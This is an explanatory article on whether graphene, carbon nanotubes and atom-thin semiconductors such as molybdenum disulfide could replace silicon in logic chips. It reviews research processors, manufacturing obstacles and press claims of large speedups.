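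The remaining obstacles concern manufacturing more than physics. The group measured the high mobility in graphene without a gate on top, but a transistor needs a gate and an insulator. Lin and colleagues had warned that depositing the insulator can seriously degrade graphene's mobility, and they protected their graphene with a layer of polymer. CMOS also requires n-type and p-type transistors that work about equally well, with low-resistance contacts to both. Mobility also matters less in modern transistors, whose channels are so short that electrons collide only a few times while crossing them. A tenfold advantage in mobility would therefore not make a chip ten times as fast.

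The silicon carbide may be the hardest obstacle to remove. The gap depends on the graphene's bonds to the crystal, so manufacturers can't move the layer to a silicon wafer without losing the gap. They can't grow it on a finished silicon chip either, because silicon melts at about 1,414°C, below the temperature IBM used to grow graphene. They would have to build the whole chip on silicon carbide wafers, which are smaller than silicon wafers and much more expensive. The supply of these wafers is growing because makers of power electronics for electric cars buy them in quantity. But in earlier work reported by the French telecoms company Orange, the group aimed to change electronics while keeping existing production methods as far as possible, and changing the wafer would sacrifice much of that continuity.

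### Graphene as the control layer

Another approach relies on other materials for the band gap. In June 2026, a team led by Sun Dongming and Liu Chi at the Institute of Metal Research of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported a transistor with a sheet of graphene between silicon and germanium. Current runs vertically from one semiconductor to the other through the graphene, which serves as the control layer, or base. An energy barrier forms where the graphene meets each semiconductor, and the voltage on the graphene controls how much current crosses these barriers. Because the barriers can block the current, the graphene doesn't need a band gap. Its advantage is that electrons take almost no time to cross a single layer of atoms.

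*我国科研人员研制新型高频晶体管刷新全球纪录* (杨, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a vertical transistor with an atom-thin base and a measured intrinsic cut-off frequency of 132 gigahertz. This is a record for transistors of this type, though lower than IBM's figure for an ordinary graphene transistor in 2011. The current gain was 18 million, the highest yet reported for any transistor. Based on simulations, the researchers expect the design to pass 1 terahertz with better doping, lower contact resistance and less stray capacitance.

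Progress on this design has been fast. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2019) built a forerunner, described in *A vertical silicon-graphene-germanium transistor*, hoping to raise the frequency from about 1 megahertz to above 1 gigahertz. Yet the intended uses are still in radio: 6G networks, sensors and very fast signal processing. One reason logic would be difficult is the voltage needed for switching. The related transistors in *Gigahertz Cutoff Frequencies and High Gain in Graphene-Based Hot-Electron Transistor*, which also use graphene as the base, turn on at 2 volts or 7 volts, depending on the material next to it. Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, so at equal capacitance a 2-volt switch uses about eight times as much energy as a 0.7-volt one, and a 7-volt switch uses a hundred times as much.

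### The chip "1,000x faster than silicon"

The website HotHardware published *Graphene Discovery Could Unlock PC Chips 1,000x Faster Than Silicon* (Leong, 2026) on 30 October 2026. The discovery was a new way of filming electrons, and the experiment involved no chip or transistor.

In *Subcycle videography of lightwave-driven Landau-Zener-Majorana transitions in graphene*, Eggers, Inzani and colleagues (2026) fired pulses of infrared light at a single layer of graphene. The light oscillated at 30 terahertz, and its electric field peaked at 1.2 million volts per centimetre. Ultraviolet pulses then knocked electrons out of the sheet, and a detector recorded their energy and momentum. By varying the delay between the infrared and ultraviolet pulses, they reconstructed the electrons' motion with a time resolution finer than 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second).

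The film shows the field pushing the electrons one way and, half a cycle later, the other way. As the field drives them past the point where the bands meet, some electrons jump from the lower band to the upper one. These jumps are the Landau-Zener-Majorana transitions of the title. idw's *A Quantum Elevator in Slow-Motion-Video* (2026), the research team's press release, compares them to a lift that goes from the third floor to the twentieth without passing the floors between. The probability of a jump was as high as 100%, according to 张's *石墨烯中超快量子过程实现实时追踪* (2026), also in *Science and Technology Daily*. But a conventional transistor needs a low probability of such jumps, because electrons slipping from one band to the other are a large part of why graphene transistors leak.

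In the same experiment, electrons kept their orderly motion for only about 9 femtoseconds and travelled almost 10 nanometres before they scattered, mostly off vibrations of the lattice. Eggers and colleagues conclude that these limits set the time and distance scales for any electronics that steers electrons with light waves.

Nothing in the experiment computed at 30 terahertz, although light at that frequency does oscillate 6,000 times as fast as the clock of a 5-gigahertz processor. The hope of a thousandfold speedup is older than the result. The University of Regensburg's *Watching the oscillations of an electron sea* (2025) mentions it as a future possibility in connection with a different graphene experiment, which tracked waves of electron density.

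The idea has some experimental support. Eggers and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration of logic gates driven by light waves in graphene. Building a processor would be much harder. If each operation uses the same energy, a 1,000-watt chip running a thousand times as fast would draw a megawatt. At 5 terahertz, light travels 0.06 millimetres in one clock cycle, so a signal could cross only a tiny part of the chip before the next cycle began. Each switch would also need a very strong, precisely timed light field, which in this experiment came from laboratory lasers firing 50,000 times a second.

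### Where graphene could be useful

Graphene isn't close to replacing silicon in logic. Graphene on silicon carbide has the band gap and mobility that logic needs, but researchers still have to develop it into a dense CMOS technology, and the wafers are expensive. The evidence for graphene ribbon transistors comes largely from simulation. Banad, who is optimistic about graphene, proposes a chip that would combine ribbon transistors for its control circuits with new kinds of memory and optical parts. Researchers have demonstrated each of these parts separately but never all together. Banad's deliberately aggressive timetable ends with a demonstration chip in 2031, and a product would take longer.

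Even in radio, graphene has strong competition from gallium nitride, an established commercial material. Asad, Majdi and colleagues (2021), in *Graphene FET on diamond for high-frequency electronics*, put graphene on diamond, which carries heat away well, and raised the frequency limit for power gain to 54 gigahertz with a 500-nanometre gate, about four times what IBM had managed at a similar length. In June 2026, Semiconductor Today's *IVWorks’ reGaN technology enables first 742GHz GaN HEMT* reported a limit of 742 gigahertz for a gallium nitride transistor with a 45-nanometre gate. The graphene-on-diamond device would reach 600 gigahertz at that length if its limit rose in exact proportion as the gate shrank.

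Graphene has better prospects in parts that don't have to switch off. Banad describes using ribbon transistors as tiny thermometers to find hot spots on a chip, and stacks of graphene as infrared light sources that a voltage can tune. Graphene could also replace some of the metal in a chip's wiring. The most relevant proposal for AI is to use graphene for the electrodes of memristors, memory cells that store a number as electrical conductance. A grid of memristors can multiply by the stored numbers without fetching them from a separate memory.

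This matters because, according to Banad, AI chips spend most of their energy moving data, which a faster channel doesn't reduce. But memristors made with atom-thin materials last for a million to a billion rewrites, while phase-change memory, an established alternative, lasts for one to ten billion. A million rewrites is plenty for a finished model because its numbers stay fixed during use. Training changes those numbers at every step, so a long run could wear out the less durable cells.

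## Computers built from carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube can be as narrow as a graphene ribbon, but it lacks the ribbon's troublesome edges because its surface joins up all the way round. Nanotubes have got much further than graphene in logic, and researchers have built working computers from them. Nanotubes, which were Kurzweil's first choice to succeed silicon, have therefore had a fairer test than graphene. In 2010 Castro Neto thought graphene was the more promising form of carbon because its properties are easier to tailor.

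### Why a third of the tubes are metallic

An electron wave travelling around a nanotube's circumference must line up with itself after each full circuit, so only certain waves can exist there. The tube has a band gap unless one of these waves is the one at which graphene's valence and conduction bands touch.

Whether that happens depends on the tube's circumference, which can be traced on a flat sheet of graphene as n steps along one direction of the lattice and m steps along another. For the wave at the touching point, each step in the first direction moves the wave forward by a third of a cycle, and each step in the second moves it back by a third, so the wave fits whenever n − m is a multiple of three. Such a tube has no gap and conducts like a metal wire. About a third of the combinations meet this condition, so about a third of tubes are metallic unless the manufacturer can control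 how they grow.

For the other two-thirds, Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues (2025), in *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era*, give the band gap as

E = 2γa/d

where γ is the strength of the coupling between neighbouring atoms (2.7 electronvolts), a is the distance between them (0.142 nanometres) and d is the tube's diameter. A tube with n = 13 and m = 0 is 1.02 nanometres wide and has a gap of 0.75 electronvolts, which is plenty for logic. Take away one step, so that n = 12, and the tube is less than a tenth of a nanometre narrower but metallic. No growth process reliably controls diameter that finely. Bharadwaj and colleagues put the best range for logic at 0.9 to 1.3 nanometres, because narrower tubes make poor contact with metal and wider ones leak. One established growth method mostly produces tubes about 0.75 nanometres wide, which are too narrow.

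Electrons in a nanotube can scatter only forwards or backwards, and reversing one takes a large change in momentum. They can therefore travel more than a micrometre without turning back, much further than the length of a modern transistor's channel. But a single tube carries at most 25 to 30 microamps, so matching silicon's current takes 50 to 200 tubes side by side in every micrometre of a transistor's width. A single metallic tube permanently connects the source to the drain, and a transistor with ten unsorted tubes has less than a 2% chance of containing no metallic ones.

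### Stanford's one-bit computer

Max Shulaker, Subhasish Mitra and their colleagues at Stanford built the first nanotube computer in 2013. It had 178 transistors and worked on one bit at a time with a single instruction, according to Scientific American's *Carbon Nanotube Computer Hints at Future Beyond Silicon Semiconductors*. The instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is negative. Physics Today's *The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three dimensional* explains that this instruction can carry out any calculation, given enough time and memory. The computer switched between counting and sorting numbers, fetched its data from an external memory, and ran at 1 kilohertz.

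The team grew its tubes on quartz, which lines most of them up, and then moved them to a silicon wafer. To remove the metallic tubes, it used the gates to switch off the semiconducting ones and applied a high voltage. Only the metallic tubes carried current, and they burned out. Some of the remaining tubes still lay at an angle and could connect the wrong points. Stanford Engineering's *Stanford engineers build first computer based on carbon nanotube technology* describes an algorithm that lays out each circuit so that it works wherever the crooked tubes fall. The article attributes the small number of transistors to the limits of the university's facilities.

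PBS's *World's first carbon nanotube computer is slow but promising* quotes Mitra comparing the machine's capabilities with those of Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004. The 1971 chip had 2,300 transistors and a clock speed of 740 kilohertz, so even this comparison is generous to the nanotube machine. Intel's desktop processors of 2013 had about 1.4 billion transistors and ran at around 3.5 gigahertz.

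### MIT's processor and the purity problem

Shulaker moved to MIT, where his group built a far more conventional processor. *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills, Lau and colleagues, 2019) describes RV16X-NANO, a 16-bit chip with 14,702 transistors and more than 10 million nanotubes. It uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that commercial chips and a later molybdenum disulfide processor also use. The chip executed all 31 instructions in its version of the set, and its first program printed a greeting beginning "Hello, world!"

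CMOS requires both n-type and p-type transistors. The group made the p-type ones with platinum contacts under silicon oxide, and the n-type ones with titanium contacts under hafnium oxide. In a separate test of this process, all 10,400 logic gates on a die worked.

Hills and colleagues dipped wafers in a solution of nanotubes already sorted to about 99.99% semiconducting, rather than growing the tubes in place. Dipping leaves clumps as well as single tubes, so they coated the wafer with a polymer that helps single tubes stick and then shook the clumps loose with ultrasound in a solvent. This cut the density of clumps more than 250-fold.

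Even at that purity, 10 million tubes include about a thousand metallic ones, or roughly one for every fifteen transistors. Metallic tubes waste power and, more seriously, make logic less reliable, because they weaken a gate's output signal and the next gate may misread it. In simulations of a more advanced chip, Hills and colleagues found that 99.999% purity was enough to keep the loss of energy efficiency below 5%, but a circuit of a million gates needed 99.999999% purity to have a 99% chance that every connection had an adequate safety margin.

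The group's solution, called DREAM, leaves the metallic tubes in place and changes the circuit. It works because some pairs of gates tolerate a bad signal better than others. A NAND gate outputs zero only when both inputs are one, and a NOR gate outputs one only when both are zero. Because of how their transistors are arranged, a metallic tube easily leaves a NAND gate's zero a little too high, and a NOR gate starts to respond at a lower input voltage than a NAND gate does. A NAND feeding a NOR therefore combines two weaknesses, while a NAND feeding another NAND doesn't. Designers can ban the risky pairs without giving up any function, because any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates alone.

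The design steps are simple:

1. Simulate every pair of gates with every combination of good and metallic transistors, and record the worst safety margin for each pair.
2. Choose a cut-off and ban all the pairs that fall below it.
3. Let ordinary chip-design software build the circuit from what is left.
4. Raise or lower the cut-off until the whole circuit is just reliable enough.

This reduced the required purity to 99.99%, which suppliers could already provide, but the circuit uses up to 10% more energy, runs up to 10% slower and takes up to 20% more area. Hills and colleagues also checked the principle by measuring 2,000 transistors and using the results to calculate the behaviour of a million pairs of gates. Over 99.99% of the matched pairs had a positive safety margin, against about 97% of the pairs in which a NAND fed a NOR.

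A million gates is still a small circuit. If each block of a million gates has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all 1,000 blocks in a billion-gate chip are sound is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Larger chips need purer tubes, spare circuits, or both.

RV16X-NANO ran at 10 kilohertz, the limit of the test equipment. The design software estimated a maximum of 1.19 megahertz, which nobody measured. Physics World's *Carbon nanotube 16-bit microprocessor takes computing beyond silicon* compares the chip to Intel's 80386 of 1985, since both had features of about 1.5 micrometres. The 386 had 275,000 transistors and soon ran at 16 megahertz, more than ten times the nanotube chip's calculated maximum. The processor in Apple's 2019 phones had 8.5 billion transistors and ran at over 2.6 gigahertz.

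### Peking University's AI chip

The 2024 machine is a tensor processor, a chip specialised for the multiplications and additions that make up most of a neural network's work (Peking University, *China makes breakthrough in next-generation carbon nanotube chips*, 2024). Its 3,000 transistors form a systolic array, a grid of identical cells. At each clock tick, every cell multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running total and passes data to its neighbours. The grid can therefore fetch each number once and use it several times, which reduces the energy needed to move data. Google's AI chips also use systolic arrays.

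The Peking team relied on purer tubes. Notebookcheck reports that 99.9999% of them were semiconducting, so the chip had a hundredth of the metallic tubes it would have had with MIT's material. That is still a hundred times too many for a million-gate circuit without DREAM. The two approaches can be combined, and if failures fall in proportion to the number of metallic tubes, using both would allow circuits of about 100 million gates at the reliability MIT calculated for a million.

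A five-layer network using the chip identified handwritten digits with 88% accuracy on 295 microwatts. Single-layer networks did about as well on this test in the 1990s, and good networks now exceed 99%. The low score is probably due more to the chip's arithmetic than to its transistors, because the chip works with 2-bit numbers, which can take only four values. The power figure is hard to interpret because Peking University gives no clock speed with it, and a chip uses less power when it runs more slowly.

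The team's speed and efficiency estimates come from simulating a more capable 8-bit version with 180-nanometre features, which would run at 850 megahertz and perform a trillion operations per second per watt. The speed is unremarkable, since Intel's silicon processors passed 1 gigahertz at 180 nanometres in 2000. The efficiency would be impressive for features of that size, but Nvidia's B200, available in 2024, has 208 billion transistors and performs about 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt.

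### The tenfold advantage

Press coverage of all three machines mentions that nanotubes could be about ten times as efficient as silicon. MIT News presented this as a promise in 2019, and Zhang Zhiyong of the Peking team claims a tenfold advantage in speed and power consumption, but Hills and colleagues call the gain "projected".

The projection usually refers to the energy-delay product, which is the energy an operation uses multiplied by the time it takes. A tenfold improvement could mean using about a third of the energy and running about three times as fast. A data centre short of electricity would then get about three times as much computing per watt. Designers could trade away some speed to save more energy, but they wouldn't get a tenfold improvement in both.

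The simulated transistors also differ greatly from the ones in the processor. Hills and colleagues modelled an advanced chip with gates 9 nanometres long, a supply of 0.5 volts and 500 tubes per micrometre. RV16X-NANO has transistors about a hundred times as long, a supply of 1.8 volts and 40 to 60 tubes per micrometre. The higher voltage alone multiplies switching energy by 13.

The group measured a total power of 969 microwatts at 10 kilohertz, most of it leakage. That is 0.066 microwatts per transistor, so a hundred billion such transistors would draw 6,600 watts while running at only 10 kilohertz. Smaller transistors would contain fewer tubes and leak less, so this figure is a poor guide to the eventual limits of nanotubes, but the processor provides no evidence that nanotubes save energy.

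Single transistors provide better evidence. In 2023 Peking University reported that its aligned-nanotube transistors had outperformed silicon ones from the 10-nanometre node, which supports the claim about current and speed. But nanotube transistors are harder to turn off. Bharadwaj and colleagues say the best measured ones need 73 to 94 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, compared with 65 to 70 for silicon and a theoretical minimum of 60. They attribute the poor result in 5-nanometre devices to electrons tunnelling straight from source to drain.

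Circuits also lose some of the advantage of single transistors. The number and position of tubes vary from one transistor to the next, and the slowest parts limit the speed of the whole chip. Chen (2022) puts the loss from this variation at over 40% of performance in AI accelerators, and proposes a design in which each part of the chip runs at its own best speed. If that loss applied in full to the projected tenfold gain, the gain would be sixfold or less.

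### From a working chip to a product

Shulaker said in 2019 that nanotube products could be on sale in as few as five years, according to TechSpot's *Existing processors could get a boost from swapping silicon for carbon nanotubes*. More than seven years later, nanotube processors are still research devices. The number of transistors per processor grew 83-fold between 2013 and 2019, doubling every 11 months. At that rate, a nanotube processor would reach a hundred billion transistors around 2041, but the rate is unreliable because it is based on only two machines, and the 2024 chip was smaller than its predecessor.

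Some manufacturing has moved into factories. In 2020 the MIT group reported making nanotube transistors on 200-millimetre wafers at an Analog Devices plant and at SkyWater, an American contract chipmaker. It had also cut the time for depositing tubes from 48 hours to 150 seconds, which matters a great deal for cost. The transistors were still large, however, and the leading chipmakers use 300-millimetre wafers and would need dense, evenly spaced tubes on all of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues name purification, unreliable contacts and the gradual drift of transistors under voltage as the remaining barriers. Short demonstrations don't test whether drift would stop a data-centre chip from working for the years it has to last.

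Nanotubes are more likely to succeed on top of silicon than as a replacement for it. Making silicon transistors takes temperatures above 1,000°C, which would destroy any wiring underneath. The MIT group kept its whole process for making nanotube transistors below about 325°C, so it could put wires both above and below them. In December 2025, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities presented a chip from SkyWater's production line with layers of memory and nanotube transistors above ordinary silicon circuits. In early tests it ran about four times as fast as a comparable flat chip, and in simulations, taller stacks were up to twelve times as fast. Most of that gain comes from putting memory closer to logic, which shortens the distance data has to travel, so the nanotubes don't have to be better switches than the silicon below them.

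## Atom-thin semiconductors

Molybdenum disulfide forms sheets like graphene, but it is a semiconductor. Chipmakers don't have to cut it into perfect ribbons to give it a band gap, or separate out metallic pieces as they must with nanotubes. Each sheet is three atoms thick, with a layer of molybdenum between two layers of sulfur. Tungsten disulfide and tungsten diselenide have the same structure. *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026) gives the band gaps of these materials as 1 to 2 electronvolts, compared with 1.12 for silicon.

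Atom-thin semiconductors have poor carrier mobility. *Scaling Nanoribbon Transistors with Monolayer Transition Metal Dichalcogenides* (Peña, Persson and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 to 60 cm²/Vs in molybdenum disulfide, and the best recent wafers exceed 100, compared with about 500 for silicon technology. But silicon loses its mobility when it is very thin, and transistors with very short gates need very thin channels.

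### Why a shorter gate needs a thinner channel

When a transistor is off, the gate maintains the energy barrier that keeps electrons in the source. The voltage on the drain, at the other end of the channel, tends to lower that barrier. This effect is negligible in a long transistor because the drain is so far away, but in a short one it lets current leak.

The drain's influence fades over a characteristic distance λ. For a channel with a gate above and below, a standard estimate is

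λ = √(ε₁t₁t₂ / 2ε₂)

where t₁ is the thickness of the channel, t₂ is the thickness of the insulator, and ε₁ and ε₂ are their permittivities, which measure how strongly each material responds to an electric field. As a rule of thumb, the gate should be at least five times as long as λ. Silicon's permittivity is three times that of silicon dioxide, so with 1 nanometre of insulator, a silicon channel 5 nanometres thick has a λ of 2.7 nanometres and needs a gate about 14 nanometres long. A channel 0.7 nanometres thick, the thickness of one sheet of molybdenum disulfide, could work with a gate of about 5 nanometres if its permittivity were the same. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, likewise say that gates shorter than 10 nanometres need channels well under 5 nanometres thick.

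Chipmakers have also improved control of the channel by wrapping the gate around more of it. In the newest transistors, the gate surrounds each thin silicon sheet in a stack, so no sides are left to cover.

Thinning the silicon further makes its surfaces scatter electrons more strongly. An electron in a film has a minimum energy proportional to 1/t², where t is the film's thickness, so each small step in the surface changes the electron's energy and can scatter it. By a simple estimate, a step one atomic layer high shifts the energy by about 0.004 electronvolts in a 3-nanometre silicon film and by more than 0.1 electronvolts, or four times the typical thermal energy, in a 1-nanometre film. Scattering grows with the square of the shift, so in this model mobility is proportional to the sixth power of thickness, and halving the thickness cuts mobility 64-fold. Peña and colleagues doubt that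 silicon channels thinner than 3 nanometres will be practical.

A single sheet of molybdenum disulfide has no steps in thickness, because its crystal structure fixes how thick it is. Its atoms also use all their bonds within the sheet, while atoms at a cut silicon surface have spare bonds that can trap electrons. So the sheet keeps its modest mobility at a thickness where silicon has lost nearly all of its own.

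Electrons in molybdenum disulfide are heavy, which makes the material slow but helps in very short transistors. Below about 10 nanometres, electrons can tunnel through the barrier from source to drain, and heavier electrons tunnel less. Graphene's electrons are light and fast, and it has no band gap to block them.

### The two computers of 2025

*A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors* (Ao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor built at Fudan University in Shanghai from about 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors. It runs the same open instruction set as MIT's nanotube chip, but with 32-bit numbers. Its arithmetic unit handles one bit at a time, so an addition takes 32 clock cycles. At its clock speed of 1 kilohertz, the processor can do about 31 additions a second.

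Because the chip has only n-type transistors, each logic gate needs a load transistor that stays on to pull the output up, which wastes current whenever the output is low. The chip used 0.43 milliwatts. At the same power per transistor, a hundred billion of these transistors would draw 7,300 watts at 1 kilohertz, slightly more than the same number of MIT's nanotube transistors would draw at 10 kilohertz.

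Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025) reports that 99.92% of the individual transistors worked, as did 99.77% of the inverters, the simplest logic gates. But only 7% of the 64-bit registers, which have 1,152 transistors each, worked. If randomly scattered dead transistors were the only problem, about 40% of the registers should have worked. Most of that 40% must therefore have failed for another reason, such as faulty wiring, clustered defects or transistors that work alone but don't match their neighbours. The Fudan team blames its cleanroom and tools, which fall short of industrial standards.

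Penn State's computer followed in June 2025. Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer*, built its CMOS circuits by pairing n-type molybdenum disulfide with p-type tungsten diselenide. The computer has about a thousand transistors of each type and, like Stanford's nanotube computer, only one instruction, which is based on subtraction. It ran at up to 25 kilohertz on less than 3 volts.

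The picowatt-range power consumption that Ghosh and colleagues report is for an idle gate. Each switch takes about 100 picojoules, so a gate that switched 25,000 times a second would use 2.5 microwatts, more than a hundred thousand times its idle power. At a gigahertz it would use a tenth of a watt. Most of that energy charges stray capacitance in large, experimental circuits, and smaller devices would need far less. The machine shows that atom-thin CMOS can have very low leakage, but not that it saves energy when computing.

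The slow clocks are also weak evidence of the material's limits. Trakarnvanich and colleagues cite a ring of three inverters, made from stacked molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide, that oscillated at 91.5 megahertz. That implies a delay of 1.8 nanoseconds per inverter. The longest path in Fudan's processor has 17 stages, so with gates that fast it could run at about 30 megahertz, ignoring wiring delays.

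### Both types of transistor on a factory wafer

In June 2026, chipmaker TSMC, lithography equipment maker ASML and imec reported making n-type and p-type transistors on one 300-millimetre wafer. According to Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route...* (2026), the n-type channels are molybdenum disulfide and the p-type channels are tungsten disulfide or tungsten diselenide. The channels are as short as 28 nanometres, and the gates repeat every 50 nanometres.

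That 50-nanometre spacing, the contacted gate pitch, has to fit both a gate and a metal contact. Laboratories usually give atom-thin transistors large contacts because small ones let too little current through, but large contacts take up the space that a short gate saves. Depositing metal on such a delicate sheet can also damage it. The partners avoided this by building the transistor upside down, in steps that a diagram from the VLSI Symposium sets out:

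1. Make trenches at a 50-nanometre pitch and fill them with tungsten, to serve as the contacts.
2. Lay the atom-thin sheet, grown elsewhere, on top of them.
3. Deposit the insulator and then the gate, which overlaps the contacts underneath.
4. Isolate the edges of the channel, fill the gaps with oxide and polish the surface flat.
5. Open deep holes to the contacts and shallow ones to the gates, then add copper wiring.

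A single exposure to extreme ultraviolet light printed the pattern, which helps keep costs down. One contact the partners imaged was only 19 nanometres long. Both types of transistor turned off at zero gate voltage, as CMOS requires, and the tungsten diselenide devices performed nearly as well as the best laboratory ones.

The pitch is close to that of leading silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Post-silicon era gets closer* compares it with 54 nanometres in Intel's 10-nanometre-class process. The later Intel 4 process also has a 50-nanometre pitch, and TSMC's 3-nanometre generation is slightly tighter, at roughly 45 to 48 nanometres.

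The transistors are still much wider than silicon ones. The narrowest channels were 75 nanometres wide, and the partners matched the switching voltages of the two types of transistor in devices 650 nanometres wide. Peña and colleagues say that channels in stacked-sheet transistors need to be 10 to 50 nanometres wide. The gates are also too long to test the main reason for using these materials. Trakarnvanich and colleagues cite a roadmap projection that silicon gates will stop shrinking at 12 nanometres, less than half the length of the shortest channels on this wafer.

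The partners counted a transistor as working if its highest current was more than 100,000 times its lowest, and 94% passed. The earlier example chip, with its hundred billion transistors, would waste only 7 watts if they achieved that ratio at the chip's normal voltage. The 94% pass rate is much less impressive, because if failures are random, only about one in 500 circuits of a hundred transistors would have every transistor working.

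van Gerven (2026), in *ASML, TSMC and Imec scale 2D transistors to 50nm pitch*, suggests that the process may have solved the problem of manufacturing these transistors. That seems premature with 6% of them failing. The more modest achievement is still important, because factory tools can now make both types at a realistic pitch, and engineers can improve the yield on the same equipment that they would use for production.

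### Narrower channels

It was uncertain whether the channels could be made narrow enough, because cutting a sheet leaves rough edges, which are a serious problem in graphene ribbons. In a 2026 study in *Nature Nanotechnology*, Peña and colleagues at Stanford and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden cut channels as narrow as 25 nanometres. Evertiq's *Ny studie* reported the work in August 2026.

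Narrow strips tend to peel off during manufacturing, so the team shaped each sheet like a dog bone, with a narrow channel between two wide pads that hold it down. More than 85% of devices survived at widths down to 60 nanometres. For the narrowest channels, the team printed and etched the two edges in separate steps, which limited the damage from the electron beam.

Molybdenum disulfide channels 75 nanometres wide had about the same mobility as ones 850 nanometres wide, probably because electrons in the material travel only 3 to 5 nanometres between collisions, so few reach an edge first. *Scaling Two-Dimensional Semiconductor Nanoribbons for High-Performance Electronics* (2026) reports that transistors 35 nanometres wide worked better than ones 540 nanometres wide, because the gate controlled them more effectively. Molybdenum disulfide channels can also be much wider than graphene ribbons,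 because the material has a band gap at any width.

At 1 volt, the Stanford and Chalmers devices carried up to 560 microamps per micrometre of width in molybdenum disulfide and 420 in tungsten disulfide. The tungsten disulfide result is over a hundred times the previous best for a narrow channel of that material. However, the pads are 1.5 micrometres wide, sixty times the width of the narrowest channel, and too large for a dense chip. Eric Pop, who leads the Stanford group, told Evertiq that the results don't mean these materials are ready to replace silicon tomorrow.

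### The search for a good p-type material

The p-type tungsten diselenide in the same study carried 130 microamps per micrometre, less than a quarter of the molybdenum disulfide figure. Such a mismatch slows CMOS circuits because the weaker transistor takes longer to charge the output. Designers can compensate by widening that transistor, but it then takes up more space.

A possible replacement is boron carbon nitride (BCN), made by replacing some of the nitrogen atoms in boron nitride, an insulator with the same honeycomb structure as graphene, with carbon. Carbon has one electron fewer than nitrogen, so the substitution leaves holes that can carry current. Carbon atoms tend to cluster into patches of graphene, which would short-circuit a transistor. 陳 (2026), in *長庚大學攜手台日團隊突破二維半導體瓶頸 研究成果躍上《Nature》*, explains that a Japanese and Taiwanese team prevented this by using two source chemicals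 that release their atoms at different times. The team grew a continuous single layer on a two-inch wafer, using a copper surface, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Scientists turn insulating BN into wafer-scale p-type semiconductor*.

The researchers then moved the film onto hafnium oxide and made 224 transistors from three growth runs. *Komputery mogą dostać tranzystory grubości atomu* (Łysoń, 2026) reported in October that hole mobility reached about 100 cm²/Vs, on-current exceeded 900 microamps per micrometre, and the on/off ratio reached about 100 million. Most of the devices beat the industry roadmap's targets for 2031, though Łysoń warns that the comparison isn't exact because the transistors differ in design and in how they were measured. The team still has to shrink its transistors, improve their contacts, pair them with an n-type material and lower the growth temperature.

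### What still blocks production

The worst problem is getting current into the sheet. Engineers measure contact resistance in ohm-micrometres, because a contact twice as wide has half the resistance. Wong and colleagues put the target below 100 ohm-micrometres at the low voltages that products use. If each of a transistor's two contacts had 600 ohm-micrometres and the supply were 0.7 volts, even a perfect channel could carry no more than about 580 microamps per micrometre of width. At 100 ohm-micrometres, the limit would be six times higher.

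Trakarnvanich and colleagues give 123 ohm-micrometres as the lowest contact resistance for n-type molybdenum disulfide, achieved with bismuth contacts. But bismuth melts at 271°C, and making a chip's wiring requires temperatures up to about 400°C. Antimony contacts tolerate more heat, but their resistance is about 660. For p-type tungsten diselenide, the resistance is 230 to 642 with special chemical treatments and usually exceeds 1,000 without them. Part of the reason is that defects where the metal meets the semiconductor tend to fix the energy levels where they favour electrons over holes.

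Chipmakers dope silicon by firing impurity atoms into it, which lowers contact resistance and sets the threshold voltage. The impact would damage a sheet three atoms thick by knocking out atoms, so Fudan's team had to adjust threshold voltages by using aluminium for some gates and gold for others.

The sheet has such good surfaces because it has no spare bonds, but this also makes it difficult to coat with an insulator. Factories build up insulators one atomic layer at a time through chemical reactions with spare bonds, so the coating on the sheet tends to be uneven. The insulator on the June wafer was electrically equivalent to about 2 nanometres of silicon dioxide. By the formula for λ, that requires a gate 40% longer than an insulator equivalent to 1 nanometre would.

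A Korean team may have found a way around both problems. 정 (2026) reports in *복잡한 물질 적층 공정 간소화* that the team started with a film of tungsten diselenide several layers thick and replaced the selenium in chosen places. Replacing it with oxygen turned the top of the film into an insulator equivalent to less than 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide. Replacing it with tellurium made a conducting layer for the contacts, which cut the energy barrier there to about a third of its usual height. The finished transistor needed 61.3 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, close to the theoretical minimum of 60. The team has not yet extended the method to whole wafers.

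Manufacturers also need large, flawless sheets. The best films grow at roughly 800 to 1,000°C, which would destroy a chip's existing wiring, so most groups grow the film on another surface and transfer it. imec described a dry transfer process in which bonding starts at the centre of the wafer and spreads outwards, pushing out bubbles, before light releases the temporary carrier. More than 99.5% of the film arrived intact. On a 300-millimetre wafer, that still leaves up to about 350 square millimetres of damage, which could ruin every chip if it consisted of tiny holes scattered across the wafer.

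The transistors on a chip must behave alike as well as work. Trakarnvanich and colleagues propose a test that requires at least 10,000 working transistors on one wafer, with gates under 100 nanometres, a yield above 95%, and threshold voltages with a standard deviation below 50 millivolts. Commercial chips would need to do much better. At a standard deviation of 50 millivolts, about one transistor in 740 has a threshold at least 150 millivolts too low. Under the 60-millivolt rule, such a transistor leaks more than 300 times as much as it should.

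imec names contacts, doping and the combination of n-type and p-type devices as the most critical obstacles. It plans to use atom-thin transistors first in undemanding jobs, such as switching the power to blocks of silicon logic, and Peña and colleagues cite roadmaps that put them in advanced logic only in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

### From thousands of transistors to billions

The largest atom-thin processor is still tiny beside a current AI chip:

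| Processor | Channel material | Transistors | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit processor (2017) | Molybdenum disulfide | 115 | 2–20 kHz (estimated) |
| Fudan (2025) | Molybdenum disulfide | 5,900 | 1 kHz |
| Penn State (2025) | Molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide | About 2,000 | Up to 25 kHz |
| Intel 4004 (1971) | Silicon | 2,300 | 740 kHz |
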